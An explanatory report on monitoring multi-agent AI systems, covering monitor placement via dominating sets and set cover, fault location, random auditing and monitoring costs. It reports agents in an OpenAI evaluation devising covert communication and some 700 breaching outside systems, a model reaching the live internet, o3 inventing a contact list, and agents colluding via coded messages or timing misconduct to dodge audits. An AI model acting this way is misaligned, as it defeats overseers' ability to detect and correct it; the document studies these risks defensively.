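# Monitoring large multi-agent systems: observability, connectivity and cost

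## Agents, monitors and the costs of watching

Monitoring a multi-agent system means collecting enough information about many interacting agents to notice trouble and respond to it. An agent is any unit that acts and affects others, such as a program, a robot, a firm, or a language model with tools. The difficulty of monitoring many units is older than AI. Engineers who run power grids and sensor networks have long had more points to measure than instruments. Researchers in graph theory, control theory, distributed computing and game theory have each worked out part of what an observer can learn from watching a few units instead of all of them.

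Companies now run enough software agents to raise the same problem again, many of them built on language models. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a large language model in a loop, where it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats.

A monitor is anything that observes agents and reports on them, whether a separate program, a person or another agent. The overseer is the person or body that receives the reports and can act on them. The definition includes the power to act because *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and, where necessary, override them.

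### One overseer, 1,000 agents

Suppose a retailer has 1,000 software agents that answer customers, order stock, pay invoices and edit shared records. One overseer is responsible for all of them and has the budget to observe 100 per day. Coverage, the share of agents that at least one monitor observes directly, is therefore 10% each day.

A thousand linked agents would be a lot for an ordinary company. Reid and colleagues consulted people from industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding tools that start several worker agents on one job. Agents at AI developers are more connected. In *When AI agents slip the leash*, published in The Indian Express, the computer scientist Chetan Arora writes that hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation devised a way to communicate with each other in May and June 2026. By July, roughly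 700 of them had worked together to breach outside systems.

A graph can represent all this. It consists of nodes, which stand for things, and links, each of which joins two nodes. The degree of a node is the number of links it has. A path is a chain of links from one node to another, and a graph is connected if there is a path between every two nodes. A thousand agents could have up to 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links. If the retailer's thousand agents have an average degree of six, there are 1,000 × 6 / 2 = 3,000 links, because each link counts toward the degree of two agents.

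Two graphs matter from the start. In the interaction graph the nodes are agents, with a link wherever one agent affects or messages another. The monitoring graph has a link from each monitor to each agent it can observe. Six of the retailer's agents, A to F, and two monitors, M and N, are enough to show how far the two can differ:

- Interaction graph: A–B, A–C, A–D, D–E, E–F
- Monitoring graph: M–B, M–C, N–C, N–F

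The interaction graph is connected, and a path through A, D and E links even B and F, at opposite ends. Agent A is the busiest, with degree three, and losing D would cut E and F off from the rest. The monitoring graph covers only three of the six agents and leaves out A, D and E, so both the busiest agent and the one that holds the system together go unobserved. C has two monitors, which may be wasteful, or may protect against a broken or dishonest monitor. Adding a message channel between B and F would change only the interaction graph, while moving M from B to A would change only the monitoring graph.

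Monitors that need to pool what they know need a separate communication graph, because a path in the monitoring graph does not necessarily carry reports. M and N both observe C, for example, but C does not pass messages between them. *Robust Distributed Observers for Simultaneous State and Fault Estimation over Sensor Networks* defines such a communication graph. Its sensors jointly watch a single system and exchange data over one-way links. The design requires the sensors' graph to be strongly connected, which means that data can travel along these links from every sensor to every other.

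Drawing the interaction graph correctly takes some care because agents can be linked by things other than messages. Reid and colleagues retell an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching. A monitor that recorded only messages would have missed the file, which caused much of the wasted effort.

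Coverage of agents also differs from coverage of links. If the overseer picks 100 of the 1,000 agents at random, about 19% of the links (570 of 3,000) have at least one end observed, and only about 1% (30 links) have both. Observing one end is enough for some purposes, because the text of a message appears in both the sender's and the receiver's records. To learn what the receiver then did with the message, the overseer has to observe the receiver.

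### Three meanings of observability

People who work on monitoring use "observability" for three different things, and an overseer can have any one of them without the others.

Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept of observability around 1960 in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. A system is observable if its measured outputs are enough to work out its complete state, meaning every quantity that determines what it does next. In *A symbolic network-based nonlinear theory for dynamical systems observability*, Letellier, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues (2018) describe a network as fully observable when measurements of a limited set of nodes are enough to infer the state of the whole network.

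Suppose agent A passes the same number of orders to agent B every hour, and B adds them to a queue that nobody empties. Two readings of B's queue an hour apart give both its length and A's rate. No number of readings of A's rate can give the queue's length, because they don't show how long it was at the start. The choice of which agent to measure can therefore matter more than the number of measurements. For linear systems, a matrix test shows whether a given choice is enough to infer the whole system's state. Such inferences depend on knowing the rule that relates one agent to another, and for language-model agents these rules are rough approximations at best.

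Software engineers use "observability" in a more practical sense. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used toolkit for instrumenting software, defines it as what lets people ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. This requires the program to emit signals: metrics (numbers over time), logs (records of events) and traces. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs from one run. A program is properly instrumented when developers can investigate a fault without adding more instrumentation. According to *Agent System Operations* (2026), most tools for language-model agents follow this pattern and add functions such as evaluations and prompt optimisation.

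*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logging of single invocations, of whole executions and of communication between agents. A retailer that logs only invocations could have a record of every tool call that A and D ever made and still struggle to reconstruct which agent passed what to which other agent.

The remaining meaning is access, or whether the overseer has the legal right and the technical means to look. Reid and colleagues base their whole framework on how this access shrinks. When one organisation governs every agent, it has access to the entire system. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each governs its own agents and depends on the agreement for access to the rest. On the open internet, there may be no agreement. Arora similarly notes that when agents from two companies deal with each other, neither company can see all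 the activity, because half of it is on the other's system.

The retailer's case shows that the three do not always go together. If 150 of its 1,000 agents run on a supplier's servers, the overseer has no access to those agents or their logs, but may be able to infer how fast one of them sends orders by watching an in-house queue. The overseer has full access to the other 850 and perhaps complete traces, but still cannot recover what an agent keeps in a memory it never writes out.

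### Four costs

"Can afford to observe 100" covers four costs. First, somebody has to install a monitor, which means building it, connecting it and getting permission for it. The second is the observation cost, which is the money, computing, time or attention needed to observe one agent for one period. Sending a report to the overseer then uses communication capacity and causes delay. Finally, a person or program has to judge from the report whether anything is wrong and decide whether to act.

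An example with invented prices shows how independently these costs can change. Suppose a monitor costs $40 to install, observation costs $2 per agent per day, and each report costs 10 cents to send. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to judge each report, so each judgment costs $10. Each observed agent produces one report a day.

| Arrangement | Installing (once) | Observing (per day) | Sending (per day) | Judging (per day) |
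|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors on the same 100 agents every day | $4,000 | $200 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Monitors on all 1,000 agents, 100 of them switched on each day | $40,000 | $200 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Monitors on the same 100 agents, with a filter at the overseer's end that passes 20 reports to people | $4,000 | $200 | $10 | $200 |
| 40 monitors on shared channels, each recording 25 agents, all switched on | $1,600 | $2,000 | $100 | $10,000 |

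The filter cuts the cost of judging by four-fifths and leaves other costs unchanged, excluding the price of the filter itself and any losses from what it wrongly discards. Monitors on the shared channels are the cheapest to install and bring coverage to 100%, but they would give the overseer 167 hours of reading a day. Switching among monitors on all 1,000 agents costs ten times as much to install as a fixed watch and saves nothing on running costs, but it allows every agent to be watched at some point. With a strict rota, each agent is watched once every ten days, though an agent that can predict the rota can wait for a day when it is not watched. A fresh random draw each morning removes the predictability but leaves about 35% of the agents unobserved over any ten days.

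In power grids, the cost of installation limits monitoring. *Observability Transitions in Networks with Betweenness Preference* describes phasor measurement units, devices that measure the voltage and line current at a node in real time. Putting one on every node is impractical, so engineers have tried a series of optimisation methods to find good positions for a limited number.

With software agents, the bottleneck is more often judging the records than collecting them. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reported in October that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on investigating breaches by its own agents, with 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to analyse. The company already had the records and was paying to find out what they meant. The Indian Express adds that it was using AI to sift the data and planned to devote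 more computing power to the task. Using AI as a judge therefore also costs money, and *AgentSoV* (2026) makes the same complaint about checks that call a language model at every relevant step.

People can inspect an agent's work and still misjudge it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they supervised AI agents at work on code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a good deal. The study was small and covered people checking coding work, not a fleet of 1,000 agents, but a longer queue of reports seems unlikely to help. A report can also reach the right people and change nothing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert after which on-call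 staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI has since set up its monitoring to keep human judgment to a minimum. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before a human is alerted. In September the system flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This setup resembles the filter in the table. It saves human attention but doesn't remove the cost of observing, because OpenAI still monitors every frontier reinforcement-learning run and evaluation.

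Thorough testing before release mostly cannot spare the overseer this expense, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The paper argues that testing agents over many steps costs so much more than testing single answers that most deployers cannot achieve reliable coverage, and so have to supervise agents while they run. But *Regulating AI Agents* warns that effective oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work without supervision.

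### What stands in the way

There are too many agents to watch them all, and the retailer's overseer can make only one observation for every ten. Some of what matters about an agent is hidden, since its memory or plan may not affect anything a monitor measures. Monitors may be unable to pass on all they record, because messages take time and capacity. Some reports may be false, either because a monitor is itself an agent with something to gain or because the agents can edit the records it reads. Human attention is also scarce, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as the problem of deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. Finally, some patterns are visible only across multiple agents. Arora says that none of the 700 agents in the OpenAI breach looked suspicious individually.

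Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had warned of this a year earlier in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, writing that agents that are each safe may not be safe together. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation invited research proposals on *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*. The foundation describes collusion, cascading failures and emergent collective capabilities as population-level risks, and cautions that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to large populations. It wants methods that still work when the overseer observes only part of the system and the agents have different owners.

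The foundation asks for four kinds of work. The first is detecting collusion from partial records of what agents do and say to each other. The second is tracing failures to particular agents or delegation chains, with displays that help a person understand a whole population of agents. The third is extending AI control to groups of agents that might work together to subvert it. AI control is a set of safeguards meant to hold even against a model that tries to subvert them. The fourth is developing incentives and limits, such as rules that discourage collusion and caps on how fast agents may act.

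The money comes through a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $1 million for projects of one to two years. Applications are due by 8 August 2026 and decisions are expected in the autumn, so most of the results are unlikely before late 2027. A funding call shows only that its sponsors consider a problem open and worth funding, but the foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, the companion research area, gives some idea of how open it is. Several existing proposals for defining when a group of agents counts as a single collective agent either rely on abstractions that are hard to apply in practice or need more observations and interventions than anyone could feasibly make.

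## How few monitors can watch every agent

The retailer's overseer can observe 100 of 1,000 agents a day, but one monitor can often watch several agents at once. A monitor that reads one agent's messages also reads whatever that agent's neighbours (the agents it shares a link with) send to it. The problem is then where to place the monitors so that as few as possible can watch every agent.

### Dominating sets

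A dominating set of a graph is a set of nodes such that every node outside the set has a neighbour in it. The size of the smallest such set is the graph's domination number. If the overseer puts a monitor on each agent in a dominating set of the interaction graph, and each monitor observes its host and the host's neighbours, the monitors cover every agent.

Two monitors are enough to watch the six agents A to F. One on A covers A, B, C and D, and one on E covers D, E and F. A single monitor would have to be on an agent with five neighbours, and no agent has more than three.

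The shape of the graph matters enormously. Take 100 agents in three arrangements:

- In a star, one agent (the hub) has a link to each of the other 99, which have no other links. One monitor on the hub covers everyone.
- In a path, the agents form a single line. A monitor covers at most its host and one agent on either side, so 33 monitors reach at most 99 agents and the overseer needs 34.
- With no links at all, each agent needs its own monitor, which makes 100.

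Most real graphs lie in between, and two formulas give lower and upper bounds on the number of monitors they need. If no agent has more than D neighbours, no monitor covers more than D + 1 agents, so n agents need at least n/(D + 1) monitors. *Domination number of Token Graphs* (2025) states that n(1 + ln(d + 1))/(d + 1) monitors always suffice, where d is the minimum degree (the number of links of the least connected agent) and ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 agents with at least nine links each, that comes to 1,000 × (1 + 2.303)/10, or about 330. If every agent has exactly nine links, the lower bound is 100. Some graphs need only that many, such as 100 separate teams of ten in which every member is linked to every other.

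To prove the upper bound, we make each agent a monitor independently with probability ln(10)/10, about 23%, which gives 230 monitors on average. An agent is left uncovered only if neither it nor any of its neighbours is chosen. That group contains at least ten agents, so the chance of this is below one in ten. We then put a monitor on each uncovered agent, which adds fewer than 100 on average. Since the average total is below 330, at least one random selection must give a total below 330.

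Bujtás and Klavžar (2014), in *Improved upper bounds on the domination number of graphs with minimum degree*, credit the formula to Arnautov and Payan, and note that for very large d nobody can improve on it by much. For small d there is room. Their paper collects sharper results by other mathematicians and adds its own for degrees of five and up. For 1,000 agents the numbers are:

| Links per agent | Lower bound, if all have exactly this many | Enough, by the simple formula | Enough, by the sharper results |
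|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 846 | 500 |
| 3 | 250 | 596 | 375 |
| 5 | 167 | 465 | 343 |
| 9 | 100 | 330 | 256 |
| 20 | 48 | 192 | 159 |

The bounds use the minimum degree, so the overseer should not use the retailer's average of six links per agent in the formula. With that average, 200 agents could have no links while the other 800 averaged 7.5, and each of those 200 would need its own monitor.

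With a dominating set, an agent also counts as observed when a neighboring agent has a monitor, although that monitor sees only the messages between the two agents. In a 100-agent star, a monitor on the hub misses every tool call that the other 99 agents make without reporting it to the hub.

### What the star saves

In a star of 100 agents, using one monitor instead of 100 cuts installation spending by 99% but saves little overall if the overseer pays for each observation, because the one monitor must still observe its host and the 99 other agents. At the invented prices used earlier ($40 to install a monitor, $2 to observe an agent for a day), one monitor costs $40 plus $73,000 for a year of observation. A monitor on every agent costs $4,000 plus the same $73,000. The saving is about 5%, and it drops below 1% once the overseer also pays people to judge the reports. A small dominating set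 saves much more where installation is the main expense, as with meters in a power grid.

Limiting how many agents each monitor can watch can turn the star from the arrangement that needs by far the fewest monitors into one that needs nearly the most. Suppose a monitor can handle at most ten agents. If the overseer can put several monitors on the hub, ten are enough. If each agent can host only one, the hub's monitor watches ten of the outer agents and the other 89 each need their own, for a total of 90. One of those 89 can also watch the hub. The path still needs only 34 monitors, because each watches at most three agents.

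Stacking monitors on one agent can't reduce the total below the number of agents divided by the capacity of each monitor, whatever the graph looks like. With a capacity of three, the star needs 34 monitors on its hub, as many as the path needs.

### Choosing among monitors with different prices

Real monitors rarely cover exactly one agent and its neighbours. One might read a shared channel, another a database, and a third everything in one region, all at different prices. Choosing among them is a set cover problem, in which the goal is to pick, from a given collection of sets, the cheapest group that together contain every element. Here the elements are agents, and each set contains the agents that one monitor would observe. Finding a smallest dominating set is the special case in which every monitor costs the same and covers its host and the host's neighbours.

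Trying every combination is infeasible, because there are about 10^139 ways to choose 100 positions out of 1,000. Set cover is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case exactly would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Almost nobody expects such a method to exist. But NP-hardness only describes the worst case. Some graphs, such as trees, are easy, and a solver can find the optimum when there are only a few dozen candidate monitors.

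For the rest there is the greedy algorithm:

1. For each candidate monitor, count the agents it would cover that no chosen monitor covers yet.
2. Divide its price by that count.
3. Choose the monitor with the lowest price per newly covered agent.
4. Recount, and repeat until every agent has a monitor.

Suppose the retailer has seven shops, each with a sales agent and a stock agent. A monitor on the sales channel would cover the seven sales agents, and one on the stock channel would cover the seven stock agents. Three regional monitors would each cover both agents in every shop in their region, and the regions have four shops, two shops and one shop. If all five monitors cost the same, the algorithm first picks the one for the largest region, because it covers eight agents. Of the six agents left, the monitor for the two-shop region covers four and either channel monitor covers only three,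 so the algorithm picks the two-shop region next. It then picks the one-shop region, which covers the last two agents. The algorithm has used three monitors, but the two channel monitors would have covered every agent.

Suppose instead that the channel monitors cost $70 each and the regional ones cost $88, $44 and $24. The sales channel monitor costs $10 per agent and the regional ones $11 or $12, so the algorithm picks the sales channel first. Each regional monitor would then cover only half as many new agents, at $22 or more per agent, while the stock channel monitor still costs $10 per agent. The algorithm picks the stock channel and stops at a total of $140, the lowest possible.

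*Set Cover (unweighted version)* proves that the greedy algorithm never uses more than 1 + ln(n) times as many monitors as necessary to cover n agents. For 1,000 agents, that factor is 7.9. If the best solution uses k monitors, those k together cover all the agents still uncovered at any step, so at least one of them covers at least 1/k of those agents, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After each step, at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of those agents remain uncovered. If no monitor can cover more than ten agents, a sharper version of the argument lowers the factor to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

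Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, credits the logarithmic guarantee to David Johnson and its extension to unequal costs to Vašek Chvátal. He proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can have a noticeably better worst-case guarantee, such as 0.99 ln(n), unless every problem in NP can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time. The same threshold holds for dominating sets. An overseer would therefore do better to look for special structure in its own graph than for a better general-purpose placement method.

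### The most coverage for a fixed budget

The retailer can't afford full coverage. It needs to know how many agents it can cover with 100 monitors, and the greedy algorithm has a better guarantee for this problem. With k monitors, it covers at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the agents that the best k monitors would cover. As k grows, this fraction falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, where e is the base of the natural logarithm.

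Feige's short proof again uses the fact that each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the gap between current coverage and what the best k monitors would cover. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size. With two monitors for the seven shops, the algorithm is guaranteed to cover at least 75% of the best possible 14 agents, or 10.5, and it actually covers 12. With 100 monitors and a best possible coverage of 900 agents, the retailer is guaranteed to cover at least 571. Feige also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

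The guarantee also holds for any other measure of value that starts at zero, never goes down when a monitor is added, and is submodular, meaning that a new monitor adds no more value to a large collection than it would have added to a smaller part of that collection. Coverage is submodular because the more agents the existing monitors cover, the fewer are left for the next one. The measure can also weight agents by importance, so an agent that pays invoices could count as much as ten agents that answer customers.

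Collusion breaks the condition of diminishing returns. Suppose two agents are exchanging coded messages, and the overseer can recognise the code only by comparing both agents' private notes. Observing one agent doesn't help the overseer recognise the code, but adding the second makes it possible. The gain from adding an agent therefore rises with the number already observed instead of falling, and a greedy algorithm that looks one step ahead finds no gain from picking either agent. I expect many population-level risks to follow this pattern.

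*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy selection to choose which outputs of language-model agents to audit. It builds a graph with a node for each output and a link wherever one output depends on another. A language-model auditor can inspect only a limited number of outputs in each round. Each output's weight is the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last audited, multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. The algorithm picks audits one at a time, each where it most reduces the total weight that flows downstream unchecked.

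On AgentsNet, a benchmark of coordination tasks, attacks cut the agents' average score from 0.82 to 0.44. The greedy audits restored it to 0.82, with the whole system using 54,500 tokens. Two methods that used more tokens scored slightly higher. PeerGuard, which checks agents in every round, reached 0.84 with 65,800 tokens, and a debate among agents reached 0.87 with 76,100.

The 63% guarantee does not carry over to this method, because an error may be able to reach the final output by two parallel routes. Auditing only one route does not stop the error, but auditing both does. Colluding agents pose the same problem. The evidence for the method is experimental, and comparisons are scarce because, according to *AgentSoV*, no dedicated benchmark exists for placing monitors under a budget in multi-agent systems.

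### Detecting a fault and locating it

Full coverage means that some monitor will raise an alarm when an agent goes wrong, but not that the overseer will know which agent it was. Suppose each monitor can detect only that some agent within its reach is faulty. With monitors on A and E, an alarm from A alone could mean a fault in A, B or C.

Mark Karpovsky, Krishnendu Chakrabarty and Lev Levitin introduced identifying codes in 1998 to deal with this problem in computers with many processors. An identifying code is a dominating set with an extra condition: no two nodes have exactly the same set of monitors within reach. Each agent then produces its own pattern of alarms. For the six agents, adding monitors on B and D is enough:

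| Faulty agent | Alarms with monitors on A and E | Alarms with monitors on A, B, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, B, D |
| B | A | A, B |
| C | A | A |
| D | A, E | A, D, E |
| E | E | D, E |
| F | E | E |

No three positions would be enough, so locating a fault takes twice as many monitors here as detecting one. The difference can be far larger. In the star, two outer agents can be distinguished only by a monitor on one of them, so all but one of the outer agents need a monitor, and the total is 99 instead of one. The path needs 51 instead of 34. The 100 teams of ten, which were ideal for detection, have no identifying code, because every member of a team has the same neighbours. Even 1,000 monitors of this kind could not distinguish the members of a team.

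The code also assumes one fault at a time. If B and C both fail, A and B raise alarms, just as they would if only B had failed.

Many software monitors can do without identifying codes, because a log normally records which agent took each action. The codes matter when the signal is shared, such as a corrupted file or an overspent budget, or when agents can forge the names in the log.

### Allowing for broken monitors

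If the star's only monitor breaks, coverage drops from 100% to zero. Having two monitors within reach of each agent would protect against this. Graph theorists study a version of this idea called 2-domination, in which a set of nodes is chosen so that every node outside it has at least two neighbours in it (Qing, 2026, *The 2-Domination Number and the Upper Median Degree*).

The star again does badly, needing at least 99 monitors, because each outer agent has only one neighbour and so must host a monitor itself. The path needs 51. The definition is more lenient than an overseer might like, because it sets no requirement for agents that host a monitor. If the monitor on an outer agent breaks, nobody may be watching that agent. To have two monitors within reach of every agent, including hosts, the star would need all 100.

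Better-connected graphs need fewer monitors. *Bounds on the 2-domination number* (2016) gives an upper bound of n(2 ln(d + 1) + 1)/(d + 1) for n agents with at least d links each, which is 560 for 1,000 agents with at least nine links each. A much simpler result reduces this limit to 500 and requires only three links per agent. Under that condition, the graph contains two 2-dominating sets with no agent in common, so the smaller has at most half the agents. The 2016 formula gives a limit below one half only when every agent has at least 11 links. Having two separate sets also lets the overseer run one while repairing the other.

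One badly connected agent can spoil these bounds, as it can the earlier ones. In July 2026, Qing proved a bound that instead uses the median degree, which a few badly connected agents hardly affect. The conjecture behind it came from Graffiti.pc, a computer program that generates conjectures about graphs.

The benefit of a second monitor depends on why monitors fail. If each breaks independently on 5% of days, covering each agent with one monitor leaves an average of 50 of the 1,000 agents unwatched on a given day, and covering each with two leaves 2.5. If all the monitors run the same software and a bad update takes them down together, the second monitor doesn't help.

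### One meter for a whole path

Electricity grids allow something stronger than watching the neighbours. Engineers get by with few of the phasor measurement units described earlier because physical laws fill in much of what those meters miss. Teresa Haynes and colleagues turned this into a graph problem, power domination, in *Domination in graphs applied to electric power networks* (2002). Aazami (2008), in *Domination in graphs with bounded propagation*, states it as two rules:

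- A meter covers its own node and all neighbouring nodes.
- If a covered node has exactly one neighbour that is not yet covered, that neighbour becomes covered too. This rule applies again and again until nothing changes.

The physics behind them is school physics. With known resistances, Ohm's law turns a meter's readings into the voltage at the other end of each line, which is the first rule. For the second, take a node where the voltages are known for the node itself and all its neighbours but one. Ohm's law gives the current on every line except the one to the missing neighbour. Kirchhoff's law requires the currents at a node to balance, so it gives the last current, and Ohm's law turns that into the missing voltage. (Aazami leaves out generators and loads, which add or draw power at a node, to keep the argument simple.)

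On the path of 100 nodes, a meter at one end covers the first two nodes. The third is then the second node's only uncovered neighbour, so it becomes covered too, and this repeats down the path. One meter therefore covers the whole path, which would otherwise take 34 monitors. On the graph of six agents, a meter on A covers B, C and D directly and E and F by inference. The process stops at any node with two or more uncovered neighbours, because one equation is not enough to solve for more than one unknown.

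Aazami was concerned that inference takes time. Knowing that a plan eventually covers every node doesn't tell the overseer how long a fault will go unnoticed. On the path, a meter at one end needs 99 rounds to cover every node, while one in the middle needs 50. A shorter deadline can require many more meters. If ten paths of ten nodes each are joined to a central node, one meter at the centre is enough when the overseer can wait ten rounds, but it needs ten meters if it can wait only nine.

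Finding the best monitor positions is harder here than for ordinary dominating sets. Haynes and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete even on some restricted kinds of graph, but found a fast method for trees. Aazami proved that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm for four or more rounds comes close to the logarithmic guarantee that the greedy method gives for dominating sets.

The retailer's software has no equivalent of Kirchhoff's law. An agent that receives ten orders can pass on nine or eleven, so inference from the system's dynamics is much less reliable there.

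### Random auditing

All these placements are fixed and therefore predictable. Random auditing is unpredictable because it draws a new set of 100 agents each morning, and it requires no knowledge of the graph.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents are misbehaving and the overseer observes 100 at random each day. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 35%, so the overseer finds at least one of them about 65% of the time. To reach 95%, the overseer would have to observe about 260 agents a day. Nuclear inspectors and election auditors plan their samples with the same calculation.

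A single bad agent is much harder to find. The chance of observing it equals the coverage, 10%, and raising that to 95% takes 950 observations. The chance of observing both members of a given pair is 100/1,000 × 99/999, or about 1%, and raising that to 95% takes around 975 observations. Random auditing therefore works well for learning whether misconduct is common, but poorly for catching one particular culprit, and even worse for catching two who have to be observed together.

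These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad agent they look at. If they miss one in five, the 10% falls to 8% and the 65% to about 57%.

The same arithmetic applies to placement. If every agent has exactly nine links and the overseer puts 100 monitors on random agents, an agent is uncovered only if neither it nor any of its nine neighbours has a monitor. Average coverage is again about 65%, slightly more than the 63% floor for the greedy algorithm, which shows how conservative a worst-case guarantee is.

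What happens over many days depends on whether the misconduct lasts. With a fresh draw each morning, and no use of older records, the chances of detection are:

| Misconduct | 1 day | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, every day (at least one found) | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| One agent, every day | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| A pair, every day, visible only if both are observed on the same day | 1% | 9% | 26% |
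| One agent, on the first day only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A pair, on the first day only | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An overseer that keeps checking will eventually catch an agent that keeps misbehaving, and ten such agents have little chance of going undetected. If two agents keep misbehaving together, the overseer needs about 232 days to have a 90% chance of observing both on the same day. It does much better if it can combine records from different days, with a 42% chance of having observed both within ten days. Later rounds don't help with one-off misconduct, because there is nothing left to find. If a different agent misbehaves once every day for a month, the overseer will probably catch about three of the 30 and learn that it has a problem, but the other 27 acts will go undetected. Whether a 10% risk is enough to deter an agent is a question about incentives, which belongs with peer monitoring.

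Keeping traces lets auditors find old acts. If the retailer keeps every trace for 30 days, and auditors read everything an agent has done since its last audit whenever the draw picks it, the chance of catching a one-off act rises from 10% to 96%. But the auditors then read about 96% of everything the 1,000 agents do, so they have almost as much to judge as if they watched every agent.

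## When a few observed agents reveal the others

The placements so far mostly rely on observing each agent or one of its neighbours. Electricity grids need meters at fewer points because operators can calculate the missing values from physical laws. Control theory extends this idea to any system whose rules are known. If the overseer knows how agents affect one another, repeated readings from a few of them may be enough to work out the states of the rest.

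### Kalman's rank test

The basic theory uses a linear model. Each agent has a state, which is a number such as the length of its queue or the rate at which it sends orders. In each period, every agent's state changes by a weighted sum of the current states:

x(t + 1) − x(t) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x lists the states of all n agents. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the strength of agent j's effect on agent i. The matrix C selects the monitored agents, so y lists their readings. Most papers use continuous time, with a rate of change in place of the change per period, but the test is the same. Outside inputs, such as customers' orders, are not a problem if the overseer knows them and can subtract their effects.

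Kalman's test stacks several matrices on top of one another:

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. Cx is the current reading, CAx is how much the reading changes in one period, and CA²x is how much that change itself changes. Each row gives one equation in the unknown states, and n independent equations are enough to solve for n unknowns. Rows beyond CAⁿ⁻¹ add no new independent equations, because Aⁿ is a combination of lower powers of A.

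Suppose agent 1 affects agent 2, and agent 2 affects agent 3. Agent 3 starts with a queue of 10 orders that nobody empties. Agent 2 adds 5 orders in the first hour, and agent 1 raises agent 2's hourly rate by 2 every hour. A monitor on agent 3 gives hourly readings of 10, 15 and 22. The first reading is the starting length of the queue. The queue then grows by 5, which is agent 2's starting rate, and by 7 in the next hour, so agent 1 must have raised that rate by 2.

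| Monitor on | Readings | Rank of O | States revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | 10, 15, 22 | 3 | All three |
| Agent 2 | 5, 7, 9 | 2 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| Agent 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Agent 1 only |

An overseer with a single monitor should watch the agent at the end of the chain. Agent 1 directs the others, but nothing that agents 2 and 3 do affects it, so its readings would be the same whatever state those two were in.

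### Finding a placement from the graph

The rank test only checks a given placement, and *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) rules out finding one in a large system by testing every combination. The test also requires a number for every entry of A.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, proposed a method that needs only a map of who affects whom:

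1. Draw an arrow from each agent to every agent it affects. (They call their version of this map an inference diagram.)
2. Divide the graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which a path of arrows leads from every member to every other. An agent can be a component by itself.
3. Find each component that no arrow leaves, and put a monitor on at least one of its members.

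Here, arrows run from an agent to the agents it affects. Liu and colleagues draw them in the opposite direction, so they describe the components in step 3 as having no incoming arrows and call them root components.

Every root component needs a monitor inside it because its members affect no agent outside it, so a monitor elsewhere would record the same readings whatever they did. Liu and colleagues prove that both linear and nonlinear systems need at least as many monitors as they have root components.

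Suppose there are six agents, A to F. A affects B, C and D, D affects E, and E and F affect each other. The three root components are B, C, and the pair E and F, so the overseer needs at least three monitors, one on B, one on C and one on either E or F. If every link carried effects in both directions, all six agents would form one component and the lower bound would drop to one monitor, while the smallest dominating set would contain two agents.

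Liu and colleagues applied the method to metabolism. A cell's metabolites are the substances that its chemical reactions use and produce, and biologists can measure only some of them at once. The calculation covered three organisms:

| Organism | Metabolites | Metabolites to measure | Share | Share of metabolites in the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 1,668 | 96 | 5.8% | 91% |
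| Yeast | 1,060 | 99 | 9.3% | 88% |
| Human | 2,763 | 293 | 10.6% | 83% |

The shares of metabolites that biologists must measure are small, roughly 5–10%, because most metabolites belong to one giant component that affects metabolites outside it and so needs no monitor of its own. Many of those they must measure are pure products, which no reaction uses up and which therefore don't affect any other metabolite. In *E. coli*, pure products account for 60 of the 96 metabolites that must be measured.

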